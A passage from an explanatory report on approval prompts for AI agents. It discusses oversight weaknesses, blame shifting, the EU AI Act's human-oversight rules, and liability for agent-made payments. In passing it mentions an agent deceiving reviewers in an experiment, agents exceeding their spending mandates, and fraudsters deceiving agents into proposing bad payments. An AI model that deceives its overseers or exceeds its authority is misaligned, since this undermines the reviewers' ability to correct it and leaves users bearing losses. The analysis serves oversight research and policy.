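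The other task is to determine what the user wants. Wang and colleagues point out that a request such as "fix this bug" often doesn't contain this information, so even a perfect model couldn't infer it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own computer, or also the shared copies their colleagues use. Anthropic's classifier is meant to block the agent from deleting the shared copies. That prevents damage if the user meant only their own copies, but stops the agent from finishing the task if they meant both.

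The agent could ask which branches the user means. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which letting agents ask clarifying questions improved their task success by up to 74%. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask, unless the user's instructions call for questions. This saves the user an interruption, but a question about which branches to delete is easier to answer than a prompt showing the command, and only the user knows which ones they meant.

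## Who answers for an approval that nobody could properly judge?

Even when an approval catches nothing, it records that a person agreed to the action and moves some of the responsibility for the result to that person. Anthropic's testers approved about six in seven dangerous commands. If one of those commands had run at work and deleted a customer database, the log would have recorded that an employee approved it, but not whether the employee could have understood it.

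*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives an early example of a sign-off step. In 2015 Tesla proposed that a self-driving car would change lanes only after the driver had "signed off" by clicking the turn signal. The driver would remain responsible even though the car did the driving.

### The nearest person takes the blame

Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent and so protecting the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

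One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was draining the cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but they were acting on false information from a badly designed control room, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes.

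In 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 faced a similar problem. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and one pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall alarm. Whenever the pilots began to correct the angle, the alarm came back on. The plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

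Elish points out that certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot enough time to take over. If the handover causes the accident, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. An agent's approval prompt could create the same problem. If the harness displayed the request and waited for an answer, as its developers intended, an investigator who only checks whether each part worked will blame the person who clicked.

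Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault, and partly because the technicians had no way to see it. A record of what an approval prompt displayed might protect an approver in the same way.

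Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it happens. She studied public blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. But she warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights, so someone who clicked "approve" on a fraudulent payment may never ask for a refund.

### Rules that assume people can check

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents covering software such as programs that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green found that the policies depend on people catching the software's mistakes, although most research suggests people can't do this reliably. Several called for "meaningful" oversight, but none defined it.

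Green's second objection is that these policies can make matters worse, because officials may adopt a flawed system believing that a person will correct it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program, but let judges consult it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. Green replies that judges often override such programs in harsher and racially biased ways.

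The same policies can shift blame onto lower-ranking staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed the detectives and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Green holds the chief and the companies that sold the system more responsible than the detectives, because they had decided to use it. A company that gives an unreliable agent access to its live systems, on the grounds that staff approve every step, would be making a similar choice.

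Green would require evidence before anyone relies on human oversight. A government agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. It would then have to show through experiments that people can oversee it, first with members of the public in a laboratory, then with the professionals who would use it. The agency would publish this evidence, wait for public approval, and keep monitoring the results afterwards.

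The equivalent for an agent would be to plant harmful proposals and measure how often reviewers catch them, and how often they refuse harmless ones, before counting the approval prompt as a safeguard. The test would have to resemble the real work. A large company could run one itself, but a developer working alone would have to rely on the agent's maker.

Green's evidence applies only partly to agents. Much of it concerns predictions, which algorithms often make more accurately than people, so people who overrule them tend to add errors. But users know whether they want a particular file deleted at least as well as an algorithm can predict it.

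### Reasons to keep the human step

Green does not want to abolish human oversight, and cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green thinks officials need discretion because rules written in advance can't fit every case. Agents create a similar need. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers can't test every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so someone has to judge its actions while it works. An automated reviewer can make some of these judgments, but only the user knows what they want.

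People also need to be able to challenge decisions that affect them. If an agent proposes to reject an insurance claim and an employee approves the rejection, the customer can ask that employee to explain it and change it. This doesn't help if the employee approved by reflex and has no reasons to give.

Responsibility can also make people more careful. In the maze experiments, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more. But the threat of blame doesn't help when the transaction is unreadable. It may even do harm if the approver bears the whole loss, because the company that designed the prompt then has less reason to improve it. Deterrence is therefore a reason to make that company share the liability.

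An approval prompt also guarantees a pause before the agent acts, which gives users a chance to correct a mistake they have just noticed. Even a reviewer who catches only one dangerous command in seven stops that command from running. This is another reason to keep the prompt for a few irreversible actions.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The category includes many systems used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI in some regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants could count as high-risk, but one that fixes software bugs usually would not.

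According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
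- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A European police force covered by such a waiver could still make an arrest like the one in Detroit after only one person had checked the match.

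The article requires the two people to verify the match separately, but it doesn't explicitly require them to use different evidence. The Bybit theft showed that several people who rely on the same false display may provide no more protection than one person.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly before that date (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

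### Would an approve button be enough?

A bare approve button probably isn't enough on its own. It lets a reviewer reject a proposed action, but it doesn't help them interpret the action or let them stop the agent between prompts. The provider could add a stop button and better information, and leave some measures, such as training, to the organisation that uses the system.

A provider might also add a notice about automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) expect some providers to assume that giving notice fulfills their duty. They argue that it doesn't, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so somebody has to check whether the measures work. In the HAT-Lab experiment, fewer than one in ten people who saw only a disclaimer noticed the agent's deception, which supports their doubt about notices.

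Laux and Ruschemeier would extend the duty to the organisation using the system, because it controls the reviewers' workload and working conditions. Article 14 mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, but Article 26 requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that expects one person to approve hundreds of actions an hour would struggle to meet that standard, whatever the prompt looks like.

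This reading is stricter than the article's wording, which asks only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the bias. A breach would also be hard to prove. One wrong approval doesn't establish automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers were told and how quickly they decided. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls the lack of a clear standard for "effective" oversight an unsolved problem.

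Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a provider may instead encourage reviewers to reject too much, because that looks safer under Article 14. The false refusals would then harm the organisation using the system and the people its decisions affect.

EU data protection law restricts some decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether an automated score had decisively shaped a loan decision, even if a person formally had the power to make it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even when everyone has complied with Article 14 of the AI Act. An employee who approves every rejection an agent proposes may therefore not count as having made the decisions.

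A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, though some official guidance treats decisions as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Green adds that pressing people to disagree more doesn't make their disagreements better.

### Payments approved under deception

Payment law has long dealt with people who approve something they misunderstand. Under PSD2, the EU's main law on payment services, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with their provider, according to the law firm Ashurst. In Britain, the provider generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment, according to another firm, Pinsent Masons. This protects customers if a thief uses their card details, but they are in a weaker position if the thief persuades them to click "confirm", because they did authorise that payment.

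Britain has largely closed this gap for bank transfers. Banks call the problem authorised push payment fraud, and Freshfields (2026) notes that the sending provider must reimburse the consumer in most cases. The customer's click still proves that they authorised the payment, but it no longer determines who bears the loss, so providers have a reason to look for suspicious payments themselves.

US law gives less protection. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, defines an unauthorised transfer as one started by someone other than the consumer. That definition excludes transfers that consumers were tricked into making themselves.

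### Purchases made through an agent

An agent makes it harder to say what the customer authorised. Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who allows an agent to spend £100 a month but doesn't approve any individual purchase. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes this as turning a one-off instruction into an ongoing mandate, under which an authorised agent can produce an unauthorised outcome.

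US law may leave the user responsible for that outcome. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that a credit card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The customer can still dispute a purchase they didn't accept or that never arrived, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. For bank accounts, the official commentary on Regulation E makes consumers liable when someone they authorised to use their card exceeds that authority. The commentary was written about people such as relatives and co-workers, so a court would have to decide whether it also covers software.

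Asking the user to approve each purchase would settle some of these disputes, though not always in the user's favour. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects them to depend on whether the user authorised the payee, the amount and the timing, and whether anyone can prove it. A reliable record of a prompt showing all three would help a user whose agent then paid someone else, but it would count against a user who approved accurate details of a payment to a fraudulent shop.

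Britain's Competition and Markets Authority confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies to purchases made through agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. In April, American Express became the first card network to introduce purchase protection for such transactions. But in May, Freshfields found no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. The UK government asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change in *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026.

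Freshfields suggests that regulators might take Britain's reimbursement rule as a model. The rule would need some adaptation, because it protects customers whom a fraudster has deceived. With an agent, the fraudster may deceive only the software, which then presents the payment to the customer as part of the task they requested.
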